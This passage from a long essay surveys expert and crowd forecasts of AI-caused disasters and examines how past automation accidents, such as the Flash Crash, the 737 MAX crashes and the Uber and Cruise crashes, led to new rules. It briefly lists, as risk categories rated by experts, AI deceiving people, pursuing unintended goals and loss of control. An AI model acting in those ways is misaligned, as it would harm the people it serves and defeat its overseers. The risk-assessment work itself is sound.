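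Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk. For each, they divided 100 per cent among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the following five years. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm on the same scale, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

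The average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies took no extra precautions. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as designing weapons or deceiving people. Cyberattacks and weapons followed at 21 per cent. Assuming organizations took cost-effective precautions, the estimates were still above 10 per cent for five risks and above 5 per cent for all 24.

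These figures are hard to combine into an overall chance of catastrophe because the risks overlap heavily. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the 24 risks were independent, with 18 at 10 per cent and six at 5 per cent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be 89 per cent. If every catastrophe the experts imagined also counted under dangerous capabilities, the overall chance would be only 21.5 per cent. The dangerous-capabilities category includes misuse, accidents and systems that pursue unintended goals, so it provides no separate figure for accidents.

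The experts in these panels mostly work on AI. In October 2024, Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters, assessed a much broader list of dangers. It estimated a 10 per cent chance that AI would directly kill more than a million people in at least one of the following ten years, compared with 22 per cent for a natural pandemic and 23 per cent for war.

For pandemics, the team could start from a base rate, meaning how often such events have happened in the past. It counted four sufficiently deadly pandemics in the last hundred years, which implies 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 34 per cent, over ten years, and then adjusted for reasons such as better treatments. It had no similar count for AI, and its members disagreed much more. Their six answers on AI were 1, 2, 10, 16, 35 and 40 per cent. One forecaster showed the calculation behind an answer of that size:

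1. There is a 40 per cent chance of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within ten years.
2. If it arrives, there is a 70 per cent chance that AI kills a million people, including in wars fought with AI.
3. If it does not arrive, there is still a 20 per cent chance.
4. The total is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4, or 40 per cent.

Most of the total estimated risk comes from superintelligence, and some of the rest from war. Very little seems to come from the kind of accident with ordinary software that Wallach and Allen described.

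### Online questions about smaller disasters

Two forecasting websites have questions much closer to the 2007 prediction. On Metaculus, anyone can enter a probability, and the site publishes a combined figure and scores the forecasters when the answer is known. Its question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction…* covers malfunctions that cause at least 100 deaths or at least $1 billion in damage, in 2021 dollars. A companion question raises the threshold to 1,000 deaths or $200 billion.

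Both questions count only disasters that involve an AI system behaving unexpectedly. They exclude misuse, such as an attack that a person ordered an AI to carry out, and disasters that result from human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the system. The negligence rule could exclude many accidents if people apply it literally, because investigators often find that somebody should have been watching or made a mistake, as with the closed valve at Three Mile Island.

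In January 2025, the median forecast for the smaller disaster was 75 per cent, from 135 forecasters. The median for the larger one was 25 per cent in December 2024, from 36 forecasters. By October 2025, the medians had risen to 80 per cent, from 141 forecasters, and 40 per cent, from 41. Metaculus at that time listed both questions beside dschwarz and will_aldred's *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country…* (2023), which is about AI cyberattacks.

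Any event that meets the larger threshold also meets the smaller one, so the October figures imply that if a $1 billion malfunction happens, the chance of one that kills a thousand people or does 200 times as much damage is 40 ÷ 80, or one half. That seems surprisingly high, because for most kinds of accident, very large events are much rarer than large ones. The reason may be that different people answered the two questions.

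Manifold is a prediction market that mainly uses play money. Traders buy shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives?* had 71 traders in October 2025. Their prices gave these chances that the event would have happened by the end of each year:

| 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
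|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 25% | 45% | 54% | 62% | 71% |

Under the rules written by the market's creator, the damage has to come from a single incident that would not have happened without AI, and each death counts as $10 million. The rules exclude ordinary software bugs and simple programs that learned one narrow task, such as reading text from images. They also generally exclude falls in a company's share price. The creator promised not to bet on the market and planned to cancel a year's bets if that year's case was borderline.

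The two sites have different rules on human involvement. A trader asked the creator of the Manifold market about a case in which people had failed to check on an AI as their contract required, and the creator called it a clear "yes". On Metaculus, the same failure could disqualify the event as negligence. The Manifold market also counts some misuse. An event qualifies if someone tells an AI to cause a disaster and leaves the planning to it, but not if the AI only helps with research.

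Traders have also made forecasts about less serious incidents. In May 2026, the Manifold market *Will there be an AI loss of control incident that causes over…* gave a 25 per cent chance of at least one such incident costing over $100 million in 2026. The market had 26 traders, and an AI had written its description.

### From deadlines to yearly rates

A forecast for 2030 is hard to compare with one for 2050, but converting both to yearly rates puts them on the same scale. When a forecast covers several years in a row, as the Manifold prices do, the rate for each year is the increase during that year divided by the chance that nothing had happened before it:

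yearly rate = (chance by the end of this year − chance by the end of last year) ÷ (1 − chance by the end of last year)

For 2026, this is (0.25 − 0.08) ÷ 0.92, or about 18 per cent. The same calculation gives 27 per cent for 2027, then 16, 17 and 24 per cent for 2028 to 2030. The differences between years, including the peak in 2027, are unreliable because people can trade each deadline separately, and a few small bets are enough to push neighbouring prices out of line. In July 2025, with 70 traders, the Manifold prices for the six deadlines were 15, 34, 45, 53, 55 and 71 per cent. Those imply a rate of 4 per cent for 2029 and 36 per cent for 2030, which hardly anyone can have believed. The average over the five years is more believable. The October prices imply a constant rate of about 21 per cent a year from 2026 to 2030.

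Each Metaculus question has only one deadline, so converting a forecast to a yearly rate requires assuming that the rate stays constant. If *P* is the chance of the event within *n* years, the yearly rate is 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*). In October 2025, the start of 2032 was about 6.2 years away, so 80 per cent becomes 1 − 0.2^(1/6.2), or about 23 per cent a year. If the rate is rising because companies are giving AI more to do, it would be below 23 per cent at first and above it later.

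Converting the forecasts to yearly rates also shows that forecasters became considerably more worried between January and October 2025, which is hard to see from the headline numbers. A forecast with a fixed deadline should fall as time passes without a disaster, because less time is left. The January forecast of 75 per cent implied a yearly rate of about 18 per cent. At that rate, the forecast would have fallen to about 71 per cent by October, but it rose to 80 per cent.

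The table converts the main forecasts in the same way. Its rates are constant ones and only approximate.

| Source | Disaster | Forecast | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2025 | 100 deaths or $1 billion | 80% before 2032 | 23% |
| Manifold, October 2025 | 100 deaths or $1 billion | 71% by end of 2030 | 21% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | 40% before 2032 | 8% |
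| Saeri and colleagues, dangerous capabilities only | 1 million deaths, $100 billion or intangible harm | 21.5% by late 2030 | 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 50 deaths or $100 billion | 62% by end of 2050 | 4% |
| Samotsvety | 1 million deaths in a year | 10% in ten years | 1% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | a tenth of humanity | 2.13% by 2100 | 0.03% |

If "a few years" in the CNET article meant three, the Metaculus rate implies a 54 per cent chance of a disaster of at least the smaller size within that time. The LEAP experts' rate implies an 11 per cent chance of the disaster they forecast. So only the Metaculus forecasters were, in effect, repeating the 2007 prediction 18 years later, though for a smaller disaster than most CNET readers would have imagined.

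### Deaths, dollars and blame

Most of these thresholds count either deaths or money, and the ratio between the two varies widely. A threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion equates one death with $10 million. The ratio is $200 million per death for the larger Metaculus disaster, $2 billion for LEAP's, and only $100,000 in the Delphi study. An event that meets LEAP's threshold will therefore probably do so through its death toll, while one could easily meet the Delphi threshold through its cost, with few or no deaths.

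The invented lorry crash from 2014, with 64 deaths and $700 million in damage, would meet some platforms' thresholds but not others. Both the deaths and the damage are too low for Metaculus. The crash is large enough for LEAP because more than 50 people die. It is also large enough for Manifold, where the deaths add $640 million to the damage for a total of $1.34 billion, though the market's creator might decide that the lorries' software was too simple to count.

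The thresholds also help explain the large gap between Metaculus and LEAP. A malfunction that kills 100 people meets both thresholds. Leaving aside differences in how people assign blame, the only Metaculus disasters that LEAP would exclude are those that kill fewer than 50 people and cost between $1 billion and $100 billion. It is unclear from the published figures whether the Metaculus forecasters expect mostly expensive failures with few deaths, such as a long outage at a large computing company, or are more pessimistic than the LEAP experts.

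The Delphi experts gave 21.5 per cent by late 2030 for just one of the 24 risks, while the LEAP experts' answers imply about 16 per cent by 2031 for all AI-driven events that kill 50 people or cost $100 billion. Thresholds can't explain why the Delphi figure is higher, because the Delphi study's death threshold is much higher too. Part of the difference may come from the Delphi study's intangible harms, since someone could expect severe damage to democracy without expecting mass deaths. The method of averaging also matters, because Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very worried experts can pull upwards, while LEAP reports medians. Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures summarize beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the definitions could move individual risks across the 10 per cent line.

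Even with a clear threshold, people can disagree about whether AI is to blame. One trader suggested that a faulty update by the security company CrowdStrike might already qualify if a chatbot had written the code, but the creator of the Manifold question was reluctant to blame AI for code that a person had reviewed and submitted. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, made human approval decisive in a question that a user copied to Manifold as *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*. The collapse of a bridge designed by an AI counts if nobody reviewed the design, but if an engineer who knows that the AI makes mistakes signs off on it, the engineer is at fault. Under this rule, a company could avoid having accidents attributed to its AI by having an employee approve all of the AI's work without checking it carefully.

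Other rules make the outcome more likely. A separate Manifold market asks whether people will blame AI for at least 1,000 deaths by the end of 2035, and its creator decided that deaths from driverless cars would count cumulatively, even if the cars were safer than human drivers. That market could resolve "yes" because of cars like those in Norvig's example, which reduce road deaths by thousands a year. By contrast, a trader commenting on Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* (2025) complained about a requirement that AI cause an incident "directly and unambiguously". The trader expected nothing to meet it and thought the result would reflect the person judging more than AI.

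A price in any of these markets is therefore partly a forecast of how one person will interpret the rules. If traders think a disaster has an 80 per cent chance of happening but expect the judge to reject half the qualifying cases, they should price it at 40 per cent.

### Small crowds, suggestion and weak incentives

Individual mistakes can cancel out in a large crowd's forecast, but many of these crowds are small. The Metaculus question on the larger disaster gained only five forecasters between December 2024 and October 2025, while its probability rose from 25 to 40 per cent. The rise may have come from newcomers or from earlier forecasters changing their minds, but either way a few people could change the probability substantially. On Manifold, the three traders on Carlini's question gave a 64 per cent chance that the worst AI disaster over three days would stay below 100 deaths or $100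 million. Because they also put 5 per cent on the highest category, the site calculated an expected toll of 142,000 deaths or $142 billion.

In early 2025, prices on two lightly traded Manifold markets implied a 56 per cent chance of AI killing at least 10,000 people before 2029 and a 55 per cent chance of it killing at least 1,000. The first probability cannot be higher than the second, because any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. The difference is tiny, but in a busy market a trader would probably have profited by correcting it.

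Forecasts from larger crowds are not necessarily more stable. In the *Ragnarök Question Series* on Metaculus, a user named Tamay asked whether AI would be responsible if a global catastrophe happened. In October 2024, 368 forecasters put the chance at 35 per cent. By June 2026, with 468 participants, the forecast had fallen to 25 per cent. Forecasts of smaller AI disasters rose during much of the same period.

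In a small group, the method of combining answers can affect the result as much as the choice of members. Samotsvety used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 9.7 per cent for its six answers on AI. The ordinary average is 17 per cent and the median is 13 per cent. All three methods are defensible, but the range of the answers, from 1 to 40 per cent, is probably more informative than any of the combined figures. One member admitted moving back and forth between 0.2 per cent and 20 per cent.

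Forecasters also read one another's forecasts. A Samotsvety member cited the 25 per cent figure that Metaculus then showed for the larger disaster. Doing so is sensible if Metaculus forecasters know something useful, but it means the two estimates are not fully independent, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if they were.

Suggestion can have a much larger effect on people who have no firm opinion. When the 2022 tournament's organizers asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction as a percentage, the median answer was 5 per cent. When they asked for odds and gave examples of rare events, it was 1 in 15 million. Experts may also be open to suggestion. The tournament's briefing on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5 per cent, and the AI experts' median for extinction was 3 per cent. But the superforecasters had the same briefing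 and settled on 0.38 per cent, so the list cannot fully explain the experts' estimate.

The choice of experts is another possible reason for the gap. In the tournament, 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Many in that movement think AI could destroy humanity. The Delphi panel, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, included corporate risk managers, academics, policymakers and staff from the British and Korean AI safety institutes. People who choose to work on AI risk know more about it than most, but they are also more likely to have started out worried, and it isn't obvious which affects their forecasts more.

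Discussion has not removed the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried group gave AI a 20 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave it 0.12 per cent. The organizers had picked people with opposing views, so a gap was inevitable, but a gap of more than 160 times is too large to come from small differences in wording.

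Money and scores might encourage more careful answers, but they work poorly for distant events. A Manifold trader who is right about 2030 has to wait years for a payout in play money and could instead use it on a question that ends next month. Nobody could collect on a winning bet that humanity will die out. To address this, the 2022 tournament rewarded participants for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say about distant events, which could be checked immediately. This encourages participants to take the question seriously, but it also rewards them for guessing the consensus, even if they have good reason to think it is wrong.

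Past accuracy would be the best reason to trust a forecaster, but forecasters of AI disasters have little track record to examine. Metaculus resolved dschwarz and will_aldred's question as "no" after no $1 billion infrastructure disaster was widely attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025. It also resolved as "no" its own question, *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs…* (2023), which covered attacks that make important use of language models. The forecasts were below 1 per cent when the questions closed, but the deadline was then so close that getting them right took little skill.

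For these reasons, the 23 per cent rate deserves much less confidence than a base rate from a long accident record. It may be most useful for comparison with later forecasts on the same question, since the wording stays fixed even if some of the forecasters change.

### Forecasts of the political response

These organizers have asked much less about what governments would do after a disaster. Metaculus has one question on it, *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people, will the…* (2024), about whether the policy response would be insufficient. In December 2024, 22 forecasters put the chance at 69 per cent. Even a strong response could be insufficient, since a government could pass laws as sweeping as those after 11 September and still do too little to prevent another disaster.

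The LEAP panel considered whether the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, whether or not a disaster had happened first. The median expert gave this a 25 per cent chance by 2028, 50 per cent by 2030 and 75 per cent by 2034. Panellists who expected an early restriction pointed to powers in the EU's AI Act and to the AI company Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model. Those who expected a later one thought companies' own restraint would make state action less necessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

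On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the order because the models were already public.

The panel's answers suggest that the median expert expected governments to start intervening before a disaster. The experts gave a restriction an even chance by 2030, while their answers imply about a 16 per cent chance by 2031 of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion. Blocking one release is a much smaller step than the response to 11 September, so this does not contradict the second half of the CNET prediction.

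## Case histories of accidents and the laws that followed

Forecasters have said little about what governments would do after an AI disaster, but past accidents provide some evidence. Since the 1980s, political scientists have studied how disasters change policy, mostly using events such as oil spills and school shootings. Their theory can be tested on cases in which automation caused or worsened the harm: a stock market crash, two airliner crashes, and two accidents involving self-driving cars.

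### How accidents open a policy window

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, gave the standard account of policymaking in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, based on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy. He described three streams that run largely independently: problems people want the government to solve; proposals that officials, academics and lobbyists have been working on, often for years; and politics, including elections and the public mood. A new law becomes possible when the three come together during a short period Kingdon called a policy window.

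A focusing event can open a policy window, but most windows close before anyone uses them. In their summary of Kingdon's theory, Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can develop a solution. An accident therefore mainly helps people who already have a proposal.

Thomas Birkland, of North Carolina State University, narrowed Kingdon's idea so he could test it. His "potential focusing event" is rare and harmful, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same time. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), he found that most such events change which issues dominate debate in their field. They are much less certain to change the law. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), he wrote that nothing guarantees an event will produce any change at all.

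His work suggests three conditions that make a new law more likely. The first is that organized groups take up the event. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, environmental groups testified to Congress more often and mentioned the spill by name. Oil companies testified less, and when they did, they talked about oil spills in general. Both sides knew attention would fade, so the companies had reason to slow the debate until people started to think about costs.

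The second condition is a ready proposal, as in Kingdon's theory. The third is a clear cause, so that lawmakers know what to fix. Birkland has come to doubt this condition. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, people blamed guns, video games, parents and a lack of school funding. Congress passed harsher penalties and money for school security, largely because it had the power to do so. He also suggests that a very clear cause can make a law harder to pass, because opponents know exactly what to resist and there is less room for compromise.

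The theory of focusing events risks being circular. Birkland says that nobody can know how "focal" an event was until its effects appear, and he has allowed about two years for that. If only events that changed policy count as focusing events, no event could disprove the theory. It makes a prediction only if someone checks the three conditions before seeing what the government does.

Kingdon observed that a plane crash gets far more attention than the same number of deaths in separate car accidents, and that two crashes close together look like a trend. If he is right, self-driving cars that kill people one at a time are likely to change the law less than an airliner with faulty software.

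### The benchmark of 11 September

The CNET prediction used the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 as its benchmark, and that response fits Kingdon's account well. President Bush signed an authorization for military force seven days after the attacks, and the Patriot Act and the Department of Homeland Security followed.

Congress passed the Patriot Act without waiting to find out what had gone wrong before the 9/11 attacks. The 9/11 Commission began work more than a year after the attacks and reported in 2004. Birkland describes the act as a bundle of criminal justice measures, many of which conservatives had wanted for years.

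After the September 11 attacks, the debate over aviation security also went beyond the weaknesses the hijackers had exploited. They had carried box cutters through checkpoints and entered cockpits whose doors did not lock. A law passed in November 2001 covered screening and cockpit doors, but the debate included bomb detectors, checks on airport employees and many other measures, most of which specialists had been discussing before the attacks.

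The response to the September 11 attacks was so large partly because the government could draw on many existing proposals. An enemy had also attacked deliberately, and within weeks someone was sending anthrax through the post. After an accident, a government has no enemy to go to war with, which is one reason to expect a smaller response even if the death toll is the same.

### The stock market crash of May 2010

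On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell by 998.5 points, or more than 9 per cent. Borch (2016), in *High-frequency Trading, Algorithmic Finance, and the Flash Crash*, puts the fall in value at around $1 trillion. Most of the fall happened in four and a half minutes, and prices recovered almost as quickly.

Investors were already nervous about government debt in Europe. At 2:32 pm, Waddell & Reed, an investment company in Kansas, started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Bart Chilton, a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), valued them at over $4 billion in his statement on the crash, *Crash Cart* (2010). The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the trading volume over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time", according to the official report as quoted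 by Mother Jones (2010).

Tying sales to volume normally makes sense, because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers. But that afternoon, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. The program responded to the higher volume by selling more, CNNMoney (2010) reported.

For example, if 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 4,500 in the next. If fast traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until the volume reached 150,000, it would sell 13,500, even though no new buyers had arrived. The official report found that the program finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

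The fall spread from the E-Mini contracts to ordinary shares, some of which traded for a penny and others for $100,000. In Perrow's terms, the markets were complex and tightly coupled. An automatic five-second pause in E-Mini trading was enough for the main indices to start recovering, a remedy Perrow would also have recognized.

Staff at the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, published preliminary findings after 12 days. Their main report is dated 30 September (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, 2010). Chilton concluded from it that there was "no one culprit". In 2015, police arrested a British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, whom American authorities accused of contributing to the crash by manipulating the market from his parents' house. He pleaded guilty the next year to placing deceptive orders, but Borch notes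 that experts still dispute whether his trading could have caused a crash of that size.

On 10 June, 35 days after the crash and 16 weeks before the main report, the SEC (2010) approved the first new rule, which introduced "circuit breakers" that stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. They initially covered only shares in the S&P 500 and were a trial due to end in December. In September the SEC (2010) extended them to the thousand or so shares in the Russell 1000 index and to some investment funds. Retirement Income Journal's *The SEC Approves New Circuit Breakers to Control Market Volatility* describes a seemingly permanent replacement that stops trades outside a band around the recent average price, which exchanges were to install by February 2013.

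This response was fast because the SEC already had the power to approve such rules and the exchanges were willing to propose them. They also didn't need to know exactly what caused the crash, because a pause in trading gives people time to think regardless of what started the fall. Borch argues that the crash did limited economic damage and that much of the interest in it came from what a future crash might do. A near miss was enough to change the rules, but the changes were technical and few people outside finance would have noticed them.

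### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The new rules did not prevent an accident on 1 August 2012, when Knight Capital, a New Jersey trading firm, sent more than 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The University of New South Wales's case summary, *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*, explains that the firm's software could not recognize when it had filled an order. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) put the loss at more than $460 million and reported that it nearly bankrupted the firm.

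The SEC's investigation traced the accident to a routine update. A technician had installed new code on seven of the firm's eight servers, and the eighth still contained an old, unused function that the new orders switched on. Before the market opened, the firm's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but nobody acted on them. During the accident, engineers removed the new code from the other seven servers, which made them malfunction too.

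A circuit breaker responds to a share's price and cannot detect whether a firm meant to send its orders. The SEC's market access rule was supposed to catch mistaken orders by requiring brokers to have controls for them. The law firm WilmerHale's note *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* dates the rule's adoption to 2010 and its start to 2011. The SEC had proposed the rule in January 2010, before the May crash, so the accident may have helped along a proposal that was already prepared.

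Knight was therefore already breaking the law. In October 2013 it agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The payment was under 3 per cent of what the firm had lost. In November 2014 the SEC adopted a further regulation on the reliability of trading systems, citing Knight among other failures. It covered exchanges and other central parts of the market but left out most brokers, including firms like Knight.

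### Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines plane of the same model crashed, killing 157.

A piece of software called MCAS caused both crashes. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. MCAS corrected this by moving part of the tail to push the nose down, without any input from the pilots. It relied on one of the two sensors that measured the angle of the wings to the oncoming air. When that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight. The pilots could counter it with a switch, but it would start again a few seconds later. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

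Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It had assumed that crews would treat a malfunction like any other problem with the tail and respond within seconds. A Lion Air crew had switched off the tail motor when the same plane had the same fault a day earlier, but the plane stayed in service after this near miss.

Nine days after the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to add instructions for such a malfunction to the flight manual, but it allowed the planes to keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In December 2018 an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime of several decades. Regulators rarely have such an explicit forecast of a disaster, but the agency still judged the new instructions sufficient for the time being.

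The Ethiopian crew cut power to the tail motor as instructed, but could not move the tail by hand at the speed they were flying. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the plane crashed. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the next day, and European regulators followed. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, three days after the crash.

The grounding lasted 20 months. Before the planes could return, Boeing had to make MCAS compare both sensors, respond only once to each high reading and leave the pilots enough control to overcome it. A House of Representatives committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing's engineers had made faulty assumptions, its managers had concealed information and the FAA had supervised the company badly. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, 790 days after the first crash. It requires manufacturers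 to tell the FAA about systems that can act without a pilot's command, and gives the agency more control over the company employees who inspect planes on its behalf.

This case meets all three of Birkland's conditions. The victims' families campaigned together, critics of self-inspection had been proposing changes for years, and investigators agreed on what MCAS had done. It is also the strongest evidence here that an accident caused a law, because policy reversed direction after the crashes killed 346 people. President Trump had signed an act giving manufacturers more responsibility for approving their own planes 24 days before the first crash.

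The reversal was incomplete. The 2020 act required airliners approved after a certain deadline to have a modern system for alerting crews to faults. Two further versions of Boeing's MAX were not going to be approved in time, and in December 2022 Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements.

### A death in Tempe

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, reconstructs the crash from the reports of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents:

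| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg, then switched between classing her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". Each switch discarded the record of her movement. |
| 1.5 | Classed her as "other" in the car's lane. It had no way to predict where such an object was going, so it treated her as stationary and steered slightly. |
| 1.2 | Classed her as a bicycle and recognized an emergency, but waited one second in case this was a false alarm. |
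| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm for the operator. It did not brake hard, because its designers had left unavoidable crashes to the operator. |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. Police calculated that she would have been safe if she had walked another 2.1 feet, which takes about half a second. Even late braking before the impact might therefore have saved her.

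Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent unnecessary hard braking, which can itself cause accidents. It had also disabled Volvo's own emergency brakes while its system was driving. That left the human operator as the last protection, and she had looked away from the road 23 times in the final three minutes. Records indicate that her phone was streaming a television programme. Five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had no formal safety plan and did not monitor whether operators were paying attention.

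Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. The company had chosen Arizona partly for its light regulation, after California stopped it from testing without the right permits. The NTSB finished its investigation in November 2019 and recommended that the federal road safety agency require companies to submit safety assessments, which were voluntary. The NTSB can only make recommendations, and the agency did not adopt this one. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

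The crash may have had more effect on a bill that failed. In September 2017, the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have let companies sell many more cars without conventional controls and stopped states from setting their own performance standards for such cars. A similar bill was waiting in the Senate when Herzberg died, and it never came to a vote. Several senators had objected to it before the crash, so it might have failed anyway. But a focusing event can also help people block a law that would loosen the rules.

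### Cruise in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her before stopping. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact. The taxi was programmed to pull out of traffic after a side impact, so it drove about 20 feet with the woman trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

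Pulling over is a sensible safety rule after most collisions, but it was the wrong response here, and no one was in the car to see why. The human driver who caused the first collision fled.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after one of the company's cars dragged a woman, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented what happened. Cruise employees had played a video of the accident to regulators without mentioning the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing that part. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, updated the software in 950 cars and lost its chief executive. It later paid a $1.5 million federal penalty for incomplete crash reports and $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report. In December 2024,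 General Motors stopped funding the taxi service.

The consequences for Cruise were severe for an accident that seriously injured one person, and the accident was only part of the reason. City officials and firefighters had complained for months about driverless cars blocking emergency vehicles, so organized opponents were ready to use the accident. Cruise also concealed that its car had dragged the pedestrian, which raised doubts about the company's honesty as well as its software. The response fell almost entirely on Cruise. Its main competitor, Waymo, kept its permits and expanded.

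### Rules on automated cars up to 2026

In June 2021, more than three years after Herzberg's death, the federal road safety agency issued the first binding national rule specifically on crashes of automated cars. It ordered companies to report serious crashes involving self-driving or driver-assistance systems, usually within a day. The Tempe crash was at most one reason for the order, which also followed a series of crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot and a change of administration. In June 2025 the agency relaxed the order, giving companies five days to report and excluding many minor crashes.

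California went further with a law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024, almost a year after the Cruise accident. Because police cannot ticket a car with no driver, the law allows officers, from July 2026, to issue the manufacturer a notice of the violation, which the company must pass on to the state. It also requires companies to move their cars out of an area within minutes when emergency services ask. The law mainly addresses everyday traffic problems and would have done little to prevent the dragging.

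At the start of 2026, federal rules still did not require a self-driving system to pass a safety test before a company used it on public roads. A House subcommittee was considering a new SELF DRIVE Act, which would make companies document why they believe their cars are safe but also let them deploy far more cars without steering wheels or pedals. Department of Transportation officials were planning to change older vehicle standards for the same purpose. Since 2025, federal policy has mostly moved towards making deployment easier, despite the accidents.

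### Did Three Mile Island stop American reactors?

A law passed after an accident might have passed without it. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 is a good test case, because many people believe it ended nuclear plant construction in the United States.

The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 can't explain the collapse in orders for new American reactors, because the collapse came first. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, four in 1975 and two in 1978. Growth in demand for electricity had slowed, and construction costs had risen. Politics had also changed. In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave regulation to a new agency. Birkland cites the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who judged that civilian nuclear power was "for all practical purposes, dead" by 1974.

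The accident did not persuade everyone that reactors were dangerous. It killed nobody and caused no damage that television could show. Industry representatives were keen to discuss it in Congress, where they presented it as proof that their layers of protection worked. Oil companies could not make a similar argument after the Exxon Valdez spill, which produced pictures of oiled birds.

The accident changed how existing plants operated. Within about six weeks, regulators had ordered the owners of similar reactors to shut them down for changes, and in 1980 they required much more detailed emergency plans. The accident probably caused these safety rules. It probably did not cause the decline it is famous for, though it may have discouraged utilities from placing new orders in the 1980s, which is harder to establish.

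Asking what policymakers were already doing before each accident helps explain the other cases too. The circuit breakers introduced after the 2010 flash crash were new, but the market access rule was already in progress. The 737 MAX crashes reversed the direction of policy, and that change is hard to explain without them. The link between the Tempe crash and the 2021 reporting order is weak, and the California law had as much to do with blocked fire engines as with Cruise's accident.

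### The cases compared

The table shows the number of days from each event, or from the first crash for the 737 MAX. An order that applied to a single company counts as a first binding step, because in two cases no broader step followed for a long time.

| Event | Deaths or damage | First binding step | Days | Wider rule | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2001 | nearly 3,000 deaths | authorization of military force | 7 | Patriot Act; new department | 45; 440 |
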